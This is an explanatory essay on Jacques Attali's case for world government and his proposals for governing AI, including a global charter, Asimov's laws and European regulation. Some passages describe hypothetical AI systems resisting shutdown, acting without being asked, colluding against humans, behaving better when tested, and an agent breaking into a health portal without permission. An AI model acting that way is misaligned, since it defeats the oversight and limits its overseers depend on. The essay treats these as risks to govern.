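# Jacques Attali on world government and the global governance of AI

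## Why does Jacques Attali want a world government?

Jacques Attali (born 1943) is a French economist and essayist who has argued for decades that a world market needs a world law and a democratic world government to enforce it. People have proposed world governments for centuries, mostly in the hope of ending war. Attali shares that hope, but his case is mainly economic. He says trade, finance and crime have outgrown the countries whose laws should control them. Since at least 2017 he has extended the argument to artificial intelligence, for which he wants a worldwide charter.

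According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Jacques Attali*, he was special adviser to the French president, François Mitterrand, from 1981 to 1991. He was then the founding president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, an international bank that invests in the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe, until 1993. He came away with mixed feelings about international bodies. In *Tomorrow, Who Will Govern the World*, a 2011 interview with Jean-Christophe Nothias for the *Global Journal*, Attali said that he had created four such bodies and that admirable people worked in them. But he complained that national ambassadors turn them into battlefields, each trying to take out at least as much as their country has put in.

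### What he means by "world government"

A world government, in the ordinary sense, is a political authority above states that can make and enforce law for the whole planet. Global governance is the looser set of treaties, organisations and informal bodies through which states and others manage shared problems without such an authority. The economist Roger Guesnerie (2007) made the same distinction in *Un bref commentaire sur le titre : « Gouvernance dans un marché mondialisé »*, describing governance as the forms of international cooperation that offer an alternative to a world government. Attali's own phrase, a planetary rule of law, refers to legal rules that bind everyone on Earth, with somebody to enforce them. Much of his case depends on his view that such a rule of law requires a world government, although on paper it could exist without one.

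Attali also uses "world government" in two senses: the democratic institution he hopes for, and whoever dominates the world, with or without anyone's consent. Both appear in his main book on the subject, Attali (2011), *Demain, qui gouvernera le monde ?* ("Tomorrow, who will govern the world?"). Anthony Judge (2011) went through the book's table of contents in *Tomorrow, Who Will Govern the World?*, a critical commentary on the site Laetus in Praesens. One chapter covers the rise and decline of "the American government of the world". A section on the present day describes the United States and China together, as a "G2", as the world government, and another describes the market that way. So Attali wants to replace the kind of world government that already exists. In the presentation of the book on his website, he calls for a government of the world other than that of religions, empires, nations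 or markets.

### The argument, and its weakest step

Goods, money and companies now move across the planet, but law mostly stops at the border, because each country's parliament writes its own laws and its police enforce them. A company or criminal that can choose where to operate can therefore choose, to some extent, which rules to live under. No state can deal with a financial panic or a changing climate alone. In a post from about spring 2011, Jacques Attali argued that the financial, climatic, nuclear and military crises of the day all showed the need for a planetary legal order.

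The book's presentation then argues for world government from three claims: a market cannot work properly without the rule of law, nobody can apply the rule of law without a state, and a state lasts only if it is truly democratic. If all three hold, a world market needs a democratic world state.

Attali tells politicians who fear for their own power that they are losing it anyway. He told Nothias that by refusing world law, they hand their powers ("skills" in the English text, almost certainly a mistranslation of the French *compétences*) to the open market, which without global law is "necessarily a criminal market". Calling it necessarily criminal goes too far, since most cross-border trade runs on ordinary contracts and national courts. But the weaker claim that companies and criminals exploit the gaps between national laws is hard to dispute, and his argument can start from that.

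Attali is most open to criticism when he argues that world law needs a world state. The jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty, in *Governing Globalisation through Law*, saw no need to choose between national sovereignty and universal rules. In her scheme, the global community defines common objectives and the resulting responsibilities, and national communities hold the main actors, states and multinational companies, to account. The European Union already works somewhat like this. Its law is detailed and binding, and its members' own courts and police apply it, although there is no European state. Attali could answer that EU members already agreed on a great deal that the world as a whole does not, such as elections and independent courts. That answer is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that law needs a state with the claim that today's governments would not obey a world law unless something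 stronger than themselves made them.

### The 2006 forecast

Attali had already turned the argument into a prediction in *Une brève histoire de l'avenir* (2006), published in English as *A Brief History of the Future*. He expects American dominance to fade and three stages to follow.

In the first stage, which he calls hyperempire, the market outgrows every state, including the United States, and companies take over work that governments used to do. Insurers and the holders of health data gain great power over how people live, since they can monitor behaviour and set a price on it. In the second stage, hyperconflict, no authority is strong enough to keep the peace, so states, armed groups and criminal organisations fight over resources and territory until their wars merge into a global one. If humanity survives that, it reaches hyperdemocracy, a democratic world order whose institutions keep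 the market in check without abolishing it.

The three stages are not equally well supported. Attali's forecast of hyperempire extrapolates from trends already visible in 2006. Hyperconflict is a plausible guess about what happens when states weaken. Hyperdemocracy is mostly a hope. Exhaustion after a world war might make people want a common government, but the war might just as easily leave one victor in charge, which would be a world government only in Attali's other sense.

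### The 2011 book

*Demain, qui gouvernera le monde ?* covers the same ground, first as history and then as policy. According to Judge's account of the contents, Attali starts with the earliest claimants to rule the world and the "cities of men" and "cities of God" of the first to twelfth centuries. He then describes government by mercantile powers from 1300 to 1600, by an Atlantic power from 1600 to 1815, by the first governments of the whole world from 1815 to 1914, and by an American world government from 1914 to 2011.

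On these dates the spells get shorter, from roughly 300 years to 215, then a century, then 97. The longest belonged to merchant cities and monarchies that were far from democratic, which weakens the claim that only a democratic state lasts. Attali might say that all of them eventually fell, but so have many democracies.

After the history, Attali lists what governs the world now, including multilateral organisations, treaties with no organisation behind them, informal clubs of governments, private bodies such as the Vatican, and non-governmental organisations. He also devotes a section to the belief in a secret world government, which he attributes to conspiracy theorists.

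Attali calls what comes next "world anarchy", meaning that nobody is in charge. The presentation answers the question in the book's title with "nobody, no doubt", and describes this as the worst of it. No country will be able to master the planet's problems, it says, and no one will want a world government either. Under this heading the book covers rule by the market, repeated financial disorders, unchecked population growth, a series of regional wars, shortages of basic commodities and the destruction of nature. It also covers a possible alliance of religious fundamentalism with ecology, which he calls "double green", and the chance that an asteroid destroys life on Earth.

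The last chapter contains ten proposals. Judge lists their titles, and Attali explained several of them to Nothias. The titles of the others give a fair idea of what he had in mind.

1. Take federal integration further. This points to unions like the EU, whose members keep their own governments but pool some powers. Attali and Nothias also discussed the pact of 1291 between Uri, Schwyz and Unterwald, the seed of Switzerland. The three communities promised each other military aid, went on governing themselves, and accepted arbitration of their quarrels.
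2. Recognise humanity's reason for being. This looks like a statement of principle on which world law could rest, namely that the species as a whole has interests of its own. The presentation speaks of managing the world in time as well as in space, so those interests presumably include the interests of people not yet born.
3. Keep a close watch on threats. Somebody would have the standing job of spotting dangers early enough for governments to act.
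4. Make states respect the international law that already exists. Governments often break treaties at little cost, and enforcing the old ones would need no new text.
5. Progress project by project, or "minilateralism". Small groups of willing states go ahead on one problem at a time and do not wait for everyone else.
6. Merge the UN Security Council with the G20, the informal club of large economies. In the interview Attali added a third body, the "Monetary and Finance Committee", apparently the one that steers the International Monetary Fund. His complaint about the G20 is that it has no power to decide anything and refers every problem back to governments. He would make its members the members of the Council.
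7. Set up a chamber for sustainable development. The name suggests an assembly that would speak for long-term interests, the environment above all, which governments facing elections tend to neglect.
8. Form an alliance for democracy, presumably a group of democratic states that support each other and encourage democracy elsewhere. Judge was surprised that Attali did not mention a very similar American idea, the "concert of democracies" in a Princeton report of 2006.
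9. Find money for governing the world. Attali told Nothias that France's tax on plane tickets was already in force, and he favoured taxes on carbon, financial transactions and tobacco. He had a political reason as well as a financial one: once people share a fund, they have to agree on how to spend it.
10. Hold an Estates General of the World, a global forum named after the French assembly whose meeting in 1789 opened the Revolution. Citizens everywhere would exchange opinions through blogs, Twitter and Facebook, as Barack Obama's supporters had done in his campaign, until the main themes came to the surface.

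None of these is a world government. The merger comes closest, because the Security Council can already issue decisions that bind every UN member. It is also the hardest to bring about, because changing the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Council. Each of them can veto the Council's decisions, and Attali did not tell Nothias what would happen to this veto. He did suggest that Ban Ki-moon, then seeking a second term as Secretary-General, could safely demand the merger in a speech and would win support by doing so. The merger is also in tension with the alliance for democracy, since China and Russia would sit in the new Council but outside the alliance.

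The forum is last on the list, but it matters more than that suggests because Attali means to use it to get people's consent. Nothias told him that Pascal Lamy, then head of the World Trade Organization, thought the world needed no new body and that change would begin with citizens voting in their own countries. Attali replied that national votes can bring totalitarians to power, and named Finland, Hungary, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland as places where he saw a real threat. He granted that world rule would look like a dangerous extra layer of power if people did not want it, which is why he wants the forum. Attali answers only half of Lamy's point. Voters who might choose an authoritarian at home might also help choose one for the world, and there would be no outside government to oppose that one.

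### Why he expects little without a crisis

Attali makes modest proposals because he is pessimistic about the people who would have to adopt them. Judge reports that he opens the final chapter by saying that nobody will ever set up a supranational government without a major crisis. In his view, those in power see no reason to change anything and are less and less able to. He told Nothias that politicians believe anything global diminishes them and send their most mediocre people to international institutions. He also criticizes the public, using the phrase "the dictatorship of heedlessness" for its habit of thinking about something else as soon as it can.

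Attali thinks fear breaks the habit, and his model is Jean Monnet, a founder of European integration. Monnet began with coal and steel because they were the raw materials of cannon, and countries that shared them could not easily go to war with each other. In 2011, the difficulty was finding a fear that could unite the whole planet. Many people no longer believed in a world war, though Attali pointed out that nobody expected one in 1910 either. The Swiss cantons of 1291 had united against the Habsburgs, but Attali said "the world is not threatened by Martians", and he did not think the asteroid Apophis was frightening enough. He thought the public found the environmental threat most credible, but his own choice was economic crime.

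Attali had applied the same idea to swine flu two years earlier. In *Moving Forward Through Fear*, a column written for the French magazine *L'Express* as the flu was spreading, Attali (2009) claimed that humanity only changes significantly when it is truly afraid. Frightened societies, he wrote, first turn to defences, which can be intolerable (scapegoats, totalitarian rule), futile (distraction) or effective (treatments). Once the danger has passed, they adapt these defences to individual freedom and democracy.

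If the outbreak was no worse than the scares over mad cow disease and bird flu, he predicted, stock markets would fall by about 15% and soon recover. A somewhat worse one might cost 3 trillion dollars, or 5% of world output. Rich countries would then have a selfish reason to keep poor ones healthy, and would have to share medicines they had stockpiled for themselves. He argued that even a mild outbreak should lead governments to prepare for the next one, with fair distribution of drugs and vaccines. That would take a global police force, global stockpiles and therefore global taxes, which would lay the foundations of a world government much faster than economic arguments could. As a precedent, he said that the building of a real state in seventeenth-century France began with the hospital.

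The column reached new readers during Covid-19, when the journalist Edward Pentin republished it in English and presented it as outlining a "globalist revolution" by way of a health emergency. Attali welcomes the institutions he expects fear to produce, which may unsettle some readers. But he does not propose creating that fear, and he lists totalitarian rule among its intolerable results. Some quotations attributed to him are fake. Lead Stories' *This Is NOT A Quote From Jacques Attali's 1993 Book 'Verbatim'* (2022) checked one passage, in which people go to the slaughterhouse of their own accord, and found nothing like it in the book, which never uses the French words for "pandemic".

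The column's prediction has not done well. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and rich countries still bought up most of the early vaccines. In 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but it gives the organisation no power to order national measures. The pandemic led to no global police force or global tax, so fear on that scale is not sufficient. Attali's claim in the book is narrower, that a crisis is necessary, and Covid-19 does not test that. It's hard to see what evidence could, since no supranational world government has ever existed. He also allows that one might form without a disaster. According to the presentation, such a government will come one day after a disaster "or in place of" one, and he told Nothias that it would be better to unite before a world war than after it.

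### Judge's objections

Judge granted that Attali's history was very useful but objected to nearly everything else. His most concrete complaint was that Attali's list of bodies that govern the world includes the Vatican but leaves out multinational companies and organised crime. Judge counted tens of thousands of international bodies in the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, and thought Attali had picked the familiar ones without asking how the rest connect.

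Judge also found it "most curious" that Attali seemed to ignore the internet. Attali did not mention the corporation that manages domain names. Judge thought Twitter, Facebook and Google already mattered more to the future of governance than any body on Attali's list, and that the United Nations had missed every chance to build something comparable. Judge's own list of possible future rulers of the world included artificial intelligence.

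According to Judge, Attali defended his proposals by saying that he had deliberately left out ideal schemes. Those in power would accept only minor changes, he argued, so he proposed only what they might agree to. Judge granted that this argument had some force, but compared the ten proposals to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. He suspected that the real innovation would then happen elsewhere, beyond the reach of the institutions Attali wanted to adjust.

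Judge overstates the point about the internet, since the Estates General would run on social media. But Attali treats those platforms as a place for citizens to talk, not as companies with power of their own. The omission of multinationals is odder. Attali's case starts from private power escaping the law, he has a section on government by the market, and economic crime is the threat he most wanted the world to unite against. Yet his list of who governs leaves multinationals out, and none of the ten titles gives them a seat or a duty.

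Pragmatism can explain why Attali proposes no world parliament, since existing powers would refuse one, but it does not excuse the gap in his description of who holds power, because describing that requires no one's agreement. Pragmatism also fits some of his ten proposals better than others. A few governments can start minilateralism and the ticket tax on their own, but merging the Security Council with the G20 needs the agreement of the Council's five permanent members, which have the most to lose from it.

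## What has he proposed for governing AI?

Attali applied his argument for world law to AI in October 2017 in Geneva, where he gave a lecture at the Latsis Prizes ceremony. He also gave an interview to the University of Geneva's magazine, *Campus*, published as *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain* ("The machine is still light years from the human brain"). Since then, he has discussed controlling AI mostly in short editorials. In them he repeatedly proposes a worldwide charter, along with several other ideas that are not entirely consistent with it.

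### Geneva, 2017

In the magazine's summary, Attali thought AI's risks were real but overestimated. He counted only self-learning software as AI, such as the programs that steer driverless cars, translate texts or beat people at go. He expected it to take over many repetitive tasks, and thought this was mostly an opportunity if governments managed the transition well. He was more worried that people would fixate on AI and neglect injustice, inequality and climate change, which he called far more urgent. But he accepted that military robots might start to act on their own, or that driverless cars might plough into crowds.

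Attali's first safeguard was to build rules of behaviour into the machines, and he recited the three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two. Attali added that people must always be able to unplug the system, because a machine might decide that serving humanity requires destroying nature, which would indirectly doom humans.

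The interviewer asked who could set such rules, since AI came mostly from private, mainly North American companies that had little wish to restrict themselves. He answered that not many people could for now, but he didn't think it was hopeless. He said a charter of the rights of humanity already existed and people were working on another for the rights of living things, which could include his principles for AI. Some form of international police would then have to enforce them. He added that the world had not reached that point, because AI was still far behind the human brain.

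His case for waiting depended on AI being weak. He said it had the computing power of a few thousand neurons, compared with a billion in the brain (the usual estimate is about 86 billion), and argued that human choices have an intuitive, irrational side that machines could hardly reproduce. Neuron counts are a poor guide to what a program can do, and the interviewer had just reminded him that a program had beaten a human at go. Anyone who accepts his argument must also accept that the international police should be set up once AI closes the gap.

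The lecture was more alarming about the long run. According to Digital Watch's *Can we put artificial intelligence at the service of mankind?* (2017), Attali told the audience that AI would one day become conscious, and that robots might then kill to avoid being "killed". He wanted humans to keep the ability to shut AI down and to make sure it never acquires a survival instinct. He called Asimov's rules a good basis but not precise enough. He also proposed that the international community write a charter of rights and responsibilities for AI, more than five years before the editorial with the same demand about ChatGPT.

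He was also more hopeful about AI than his later warnings suggest. He suggested that people might reach a kind of immortality by transferring their consciousness to machines, and that AI could restrain humanity's worst impulses. Euthanasia was the one decision he would always leave to a human. Digital Watch reported that when someone asked him about taxing robots, he preferred to tax the people who profit from them.

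### "ChatGPT 25"

By March 2023 Attali had changed his mind about the timing. In *Chat GPT 25*, an editorial published in the newspaper *Les Echos* on 31 March, Attali (2023) described asking the new version of ChatGPT for the world's three main problems in 2050. It listed climate change, epidemics and cybercrime. He did not find such systems creative or really useful yet, but he thought they were improving fast enough to threaten lawyers, translators, accountants and journalists as well as people with repetitive jobs.

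The "25" in the title stands for some later version, which would let anyone produce novels, films and software, including software that writes better software. After that, Attali expected AI to start acting on its own initiative. It could write emails in a leader's style, from the leader's own mailbox, to give orders, reveal secrets or declare embargoes. Worse, several AIs could join forces against humans. He called these dangers "much more imminent than we think".

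Attali therefore called for a "truly global charter", as soon as possible, that would recognise the hopes AI raises but forbid it to harm its "human authors". He credited the idea to Asimov. Nobody had done this effectively for taxation, nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, he said, and he predicted that nobody would do it for AI unless people finally recognised the need for a planetary rule of law.

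His position changed less than it seems. In 2017 he thought world enforcement could wait because AI was weak, but in 2023 he thought AI was getting strong. He still wanted a charter, still drew on Asimov and still demanded something above states to enforce the rules, but he had lost his optimism about governments. The editorial also leaves out some useful details, namely the ability to unplug AI, the international police and his complaint that Asimov's rules are imprecise.

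The word "effectively" matters in his comparison, because all three of his examples have produced international agreements. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspections, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large companies, with plenty of exceptions. A UN protocol covers trade in genetically modified organisms, but no worldwide treaty bans editing the genes of human embryos. Judging by these cases, if AI governance fails, it will probably be because countries adopt a charter that has little effect. UNESCO's member states had already adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. It includes praise for AI's benefits and a principle of doing no harm, which is close to what Attali asked for, but it isn't legally binding.

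### The economy of life test

Attali was calmer in an undated editorial on his website, which the site's post numbering suggests he published after "ChatGPT 25". He describes AI as the latest in a long series of forecasting tools, after augurs and meteorologists, and compares it to a hammer, which can build or destroy. He worries most about a biological danger, that robots that make new molecules might be linked to AI that designs them, and that together they might create living things without any human involvement.

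Attali proposes to check, case by case, whether people are using AI for the "economy of life" or the "economy of death". The economy of life is his term for activities that protect life, such as health, education and clean energy. He was already using it in 2022, in *A war economy at the service of an economy of life*. By his criterion, an AI serves the economy of death if it only helps to extract more coal and oil, or to design more addictive drugs, foods and games, and the economy of life if it helps to cure or teach people better, manage scarce water or make democracy work.

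That test is easy to apply to a product with one purpose but much harder with a general-purpose model, because the same model can help one customer look for antibiotics and another make a gambling app harder to stop using. The test has to be applied to each use, so somebody has to be able to see how the model is used. Some uses would both pass and fail. For example, software that finds leaks in gas pipelines helps both the climate and the gas company.

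Attali's partial answer is to demand transparency at every stage and "competent checks and balances". He wouldn't leave the decision to over-optimistic technologists, the companies that employ them or the markets that profit from them, but he is much less clear about who should decide. Competent oversight would be difficult because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies he wants to exclude. A public body would have to hire some of them, or train its own experts and give them access to the systems.

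The test also doesn't cover the danger Attali stressed in "ChatGPT 25", which is that an AI, unlike a hammer, can act without being asked, for example by sending emails in a minister's name. An AI that works for a hospital can serve the economy of life and still do this kind of thing. To address that danger, Attali would need the ban on harm as well as the test.

### His statements in 2026

Attali returned to global rules in "The robotization of life", an editorial that opens with AI-piloted drones defeating Russian infantry in Ukraine in the spring of 2026. He imagines three futures. In one, people live in comfort but leave progress to machines and lose their sense of purpose. In another, a few owners control the machines, everyone else has nothing left to sell, and the struggle over wealth turns violent. In the third, which he calls augmented democracy, societies share the gains through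 taxes, shared ownership, a universal basic income and much shorter working hours.

Attali thinks the third future would immediately require both rules for companies more powerful than most states and global governance of AI, neuroscience and robotics. The rules for companies fill a gap in his 2011 book, whose ten proposals gave multinationals no seat and no duties. But he doesn't say what the rules would be or who would make them, and he finds the scenario hard to imagine in a world he calls blind, narcissistic and divided.

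His most detailed proposal is about buildings. In "What are data centers really for, and can we do without them?", Attali calls for a "Digital Seveso" directive, starting in Europe. The name comes from the European rules on dangerous factories that followed a chemical accident at Seveso, in Italy, in 1976. Most of the directive would deal with the environment:

- Operators of data centres above about 1 megawatt would join a public register and publish live data on their water, energy, carbon footprint and types of user.
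- Governments would encourage renewable power, tax heavy water use and ban new centres where water is scarce or farmland is especially valuable.
- Centres that give off more than 500 kilowatts of heat would have to supply it to district heating or greenhouses.
- Countries in the Global South would get a fair share of the world's data centres.
- All AI models would need an impact assessment, like the ones that big industrial projects already need.
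- As far as possible, data centres would serve only activities that clearly benefit the economy of life.

The impact assessment is the only item that regulates AI models directly. Taken literally, it would apply to a student's small experiment as well as the largest commercial system, so it needs a threshold like the one for data centres. It's also unclear whether the assessment would cover only environmental damage or everything a model might do. If it worked like the EU's environmental assessments, the developer would write a report, the public would comment, and an authority would have to consider both before giving permission. That would force companies to disclose risks early, but it wouldn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

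The clause on the economy of life brings his ethical test closer to a rule, though "as far as possible" makes it a loose one. Attali's list of genuinely useful digital needs runs from health and food to culture and defence. He claims that fewer than half of the data centres now operating or under construction could meet all of these needs, but offers no calculation to support this.

"Seven threats on which everything depends", also from 2026, treats AI mainly as a threat to jobs. Attali cites an OECD estimate that four million French jobs, "a quarter of the workforce", are at high risk. Those two figures can't both be right, since France has around 30 million workers. He proposes mass training for the occupations that AI won't eliminate. He also wants a global competition policy, because he thinks neither the American authorities nor the European Commission will soon be able to contain the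 largest companies, including those in AI. That policy would address AI developers' market power, not how their systems behave. He doesn't mention a charter here.

Jacques Attali wrote in another recent editorial, "A Churchillian moment", that AI "seems out of control". Then on 4 December 2026 his website published *Avec un milliard de robots humanoïdes en service en 2030*, which predicts a billion humanoid robots in service by 2030, 300 million of them in China and 80 million in the United States. That would mean building about 250 million a year, well over twice the world's annual output of motor vehicles. The investment bank Morgan Stanley published nearly identical numbers in 2025 as a forecast for 2050, so the 2030 date may be a mistake. Attali sees the Chinese Communist Party and the big American companies as steering these developments, so any global charter would need to bind both.

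### What the charter would need

Attali's 2023 charter is a single sentence in an editorial, so it understandably lacks detail, but it would need additions before it could work.

It isn't clear who would sign the charter. The phrases "the international community" in 2017 and "truly global" in 2023 suggest that states would, probably all of them. Attali's 2011 idea of minilateralism would let a few willing governments start without the rest, but he doesn't suggest starting the charter that way. His call for a data-centre directive "starting at the European level" looks similar, but he doesn't connect it to minilateralism. The clearest link between the charter and his older work is the planetary rule of law, which he names as the condition for success. His 2017 idea of putting AI safeguards into a charter of rights also resembles the 2011 proposal to recognise humanity's reason for being, though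 this too is an inference.

Read literally, the charter binds AI systems themselves by forbidding them to do harm, but a program can't sign a treaty, pay a fine or appear in court. The duties would have to fall on the people and companies that build, sell and use AI, and on governments, which run military AI. The charter would then have to divide responsibility among them.

The ban needs a lot of work. "Human authors" would protect only the people who made the system, but Attali surely means everyone, since the same editorial warns of AI turning against humanity in general. A bigger problem is deciding what counts as harm. He lists the loss of skilled jobs among the effects of AI, so the charter would have to either explain why putting a translator out of work isn't harm or ban much of the technology whose promise it is supposed to recognise. Weapons are an even harder case. The drones in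 his 2026 editorial exist to hurt people, he counts defence among the useful purposes of data centres, and in 2017 he thought that replacing soldiers with robots could benefit humanity. A plain ban on harm would outlaw such weapons, and few military powers would sign it.

Attali's earlier and later statements cover inspection and punishment in more detail than the charter does. The 2017 interview mentions an international police, and the economy of life editorial mentions transparency and checks and balances. None of the three describes a court, a penalty, or an inspector with the right to enter a company.

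Attali could reply that great texts often start out vague. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no means of enforcement, and binding treaties followed later. This is a good reason to write a charter even if it is weak at first, but it fits poorly with his expectation that rules will fail unless a planetary rule of law backs them, and with his belief that the dangers are close.

### Why Asimov's laws are not enough

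Even if every country signed and agreed on a definition of harm, engineers would still not know how to build a system that obeys. In 2017 Attali said that nothing stops us from slipping rules into our machines. That is true of ordinary software, where a programmer can write a rule as a line of code, but he had just defined AI as software that learns. Developers train such systems on huge numbers of examples, and the resulting behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that no one wrote by hand. Rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will behave the same way in a situation that the training never covered.

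Checking is difficult for the same reason. An inspector can't tell whether a system contains the ban on harm by reading its settings. Testers can try thousands of situations, but a system may pass them all and fail in the next one, or behave better when it detects a test. "Do no harm" is the purpose of a rule, but a usable rule would also have to name particular behaviours, the tests for them and the failure rate that regulators will accept.

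Asimov's laws also conflict with Attali's other safeguards. The duty to prevent harm ranks above the duty to obey, so a robot would have to refuse an order to shut down if it predicted that people would suffer as a result. Attali's own example, the machine that destroys nature to serve humanity, is the kind of machine that would refuse. His unplugging rule can work only if it ranks above all of Asimov's laws. Asimov's law of self-protection, which he ranks last, also conflicts with Attali's demand that AI have no survival instinct. Even without that instinct, a system could resist being switched off because this would keep it from finishing a task.

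Asimov knew his laws could go wrong, and based many of his plots on this. In "Runaround", the 1942 story that first spelled them out, a robot on Mercury is casually told to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive. That drive balances its drive to obey, and it runs in circles around the pool until a human puts his own life at risk. Attali was right in 2017 that the laws are not precise enough, and it's a pity he left this out in 2023.

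### A test case: a break-in at a health portal

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent run by an American company gets into an Australian public health-data portal without permission, and the company does not tell the Australian government for three months. The agent does little direct damage, but the government objects to both the break-in and the delay.

If Australia and the United States had both signed Attali's charter, Australia could complain that the company's system had failed to meet a standard both countries accepted. That would make the breach an international matter and give other signatories a reason to care. But the company could answer that the direct effects were minor and that its agent had therefore harmed no one. Most people would object to an AI getting into a health portal without permission even if no one suffered, so the charter would need to ban unauthorised access itself.

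Australia wouldn't get the news any sooner under the charter either. A ban on harm includes no duty to report, and the power to unplug a system is of little use if the government doesn't know there is anything to unplug. Attali's call for transparency at every stage is closer to what is needed, but a working rule would have to specify whom the company must tell and how quickly. His economy of life test doesn't help much, because it concerns what people use an AI for, and Australia's complaint is about how the agent behaved. An impact assessment might help if it included tests for this kind of behaviour before release.

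Someone then has to decide whether the company is responsible, or whoever gave the agent its task, or the operator of the portal if its security was weak. The charter has no rule for deciding this and no court to do it. Australia could handle some of this without a world government by passing its own law requiring AI companies that do business there to report such incidents within days. Getting the agent's records from a company in the United States is harder and may depend on American cooperation, so this is where Attali's argument for a law above states is strongest.

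## What does he make of European and national efforts?

Attali thinks Europe should regulate AI and also build some of its own. He has argued for these at different times and for different reasons, and the two demands sometimes conflict. When asked about Europe in 2017, he talked only about building AI.

### A European DARPA

The interviewer from Campus asked whether Europe could still compete with Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Attali answered that the race was only beginning and that the American companies' lead was smaller than it looked. He said Europe could catch up if it gave itself the means, and cited China, which had progressed so fast that it was already a real competitor to the United States.

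He proposed a European equivalent of DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The American government set it up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, so that foreign technology would not surprise the US military again. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, who usually stay only a few years, choose a hard problem, pay teams at universities and companies to work on it, and drop the projects that fail. DARPA paid for the network that grew into the internet, and many people who later built self-driving taxis began their careers in the desert races for driverless cars that it held in 2004 and 2005.

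Attali's reason for copying DARPA was that military research was the main source of AI discoveries in both the United States and China. That was broadly true in the early decades, when DARPA funded much of the work at the leading American universities, but by 2017 it was out of date, at least for the United States. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, made the go program mentioned in the same interview. So Europeans were making some of the discoveries, but an American company owned the results. A European research agency would do little to change that unless European investors and customers also supported the companies.

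A few weeks before Attali, Emmanuel Macron had called for a European agency for breakthrough innovation along the lines of DARPA. The EU later created the European Innovation Council, which funds civilian research and start-ups. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi compared the 256 million euros a year that the Council spends on early, risky research with DARPA's 4.1 billion dollars. Europe has tried a version of Attali's proposal, but on a small scale and without an army as the customer.

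### What he would build now

By 2026 Attali had become wary of calls for countries to make everything themselves. In *The Illusion of Sovereignty*, he accepts that dependence is dangerous. He writes that Washington has discovered it can force a rival to yield by controlling access to its communication networks and AI applications, as Beijing has with its magnets. But he argues that if every country responds by producing everything at home, goods become scarce or expensive and everyone gets poorer. He says each country should instead have at least four suppliers in every sector.

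That advice makes sense for batteries but doesn't work well for AI. A European hospital could buy from four American AI companies and still lose all four if the US government ordered them to stop serving it. Protecting a country from blackmail by governments requires suppliers in different countries, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States and China. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, help somewhat because nobody can take back a copy, but running them still requires chips and data centres.

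Attali allows exceptions where dependence would be too risky. His list includes the most critical semiconductors, data centres, defence and secure communications, but not AI models. This looks like an oversight, since a European data centre that runs an American company's model can still lose access to it. He also says that Europe's only company with a global monopoly is ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, and that ASML gives Europe no credible way to retaliate. He stresses that much of ASML's capital is American, but the American technology in its machines probably matters more, because Washington has used it to influence where ASML can sell them.

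He was more enthusiastic about buying European in an interview with *La Stampa* on 12 February 2026. Ceccarelli (2026), in *È un bene che Italia e Germania si sveglino*, asked him whether European preference, a policy of favouring European products, could be an effective weapon. Attali thought it obviously could. He wanted European batteries and electric cars, "a European Internet" and European data centres, all of which he said were missing or scarce, so that Europe could resist sanctions, threats and blackmail. He didn't mention AI by name or explain what a European internet would be. It could mean European cables and cloud companies, or something closer to China's separate network.

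US companies control more than 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Chatham House's *EU leaders echo de Gaulle, saying Europe must depend on no-one* (2026), and American law applies to all of them. CFG's *Special Compute Zones FAQ*, from a Brussels think tank, puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%, against nearly 75% for the United States. It also describes an EU goal to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. If the EU's AI computing capacity also tripled and nobody else built anything, its share would still be only about 14%.

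Attali told Ceccarelli that Europe lacks projects and enterprising engineers like the ones who conceived Airbus, rather than money. Good projects always find funding, he said, whether or not the EU borrows jointly. La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) partly supports this. It says that European companies' research priorities expose them to a "middle-technology trap", in which they spend heavily on research but put too much of it into established industries. But the article also blames Europe's lack of scale and speed, and scale in AI is very expensive. A brilliant team without computing power will probably end up working for someone who has it, as DeepMind's did.

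He has a better point about how to organise such projects. Discussing the troubled plan for a joint European fighter jet, he said that each partner wanted to take over the project and that governments can't force industrial groups to cooperate. He would let the French make planes, the Italians ships and the Germans tanks, but he didn't say which country should make AI. An agency like DARPA fits his view, since it can pay rival teams without merging them.

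Attali wants more data centres in Europe, but his "Digital Seveso" directive would limit where operators can build them and what they can use them for. Europe could do both by building centres for hospitals and laboratories rather than for video games, but a commercial operator may need the revenue from games. He is also unfair to the EU when he says in *What are data centers really for, and can we do without them?* that no regulator has yet dared to define the threat, since EU law already makes operators of centres above 500 kilowatts report their energy and water use.

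### "Not to build the biggest servers"

Attali comments most directly on the EU AI Act in *Europe’s Choice in the Face of Global Reckoning*, an undated essay that treats 2025 as the present. He says Europe's role in AI is "not to build the biggest servers, but to write the rules", and he praises the Act for classifying risks, setting limits and prohibiting "surveillance dystopias". He also believes that a machine's decision about a loan, a school place or a medical treatment is legitimate only if people can get an explanation, challenge it and appeal. He says Europe should then lead the fight for global AI governance and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and take this message to the UN, the African Union and the G7.

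This doesn't strictly contradict his call for European data centres, because Europe can build enough for its own needs without building the biggest. But his emphasis has changed since 2017, when his answer to American dominance was a research agency. The ban on autonomous weapons is also hard to reconcile with that agency, which would almost certainly fund military robots. Reconciling the two would require a rule about which decisions to leave to humans, and Attali doesn't offer one.

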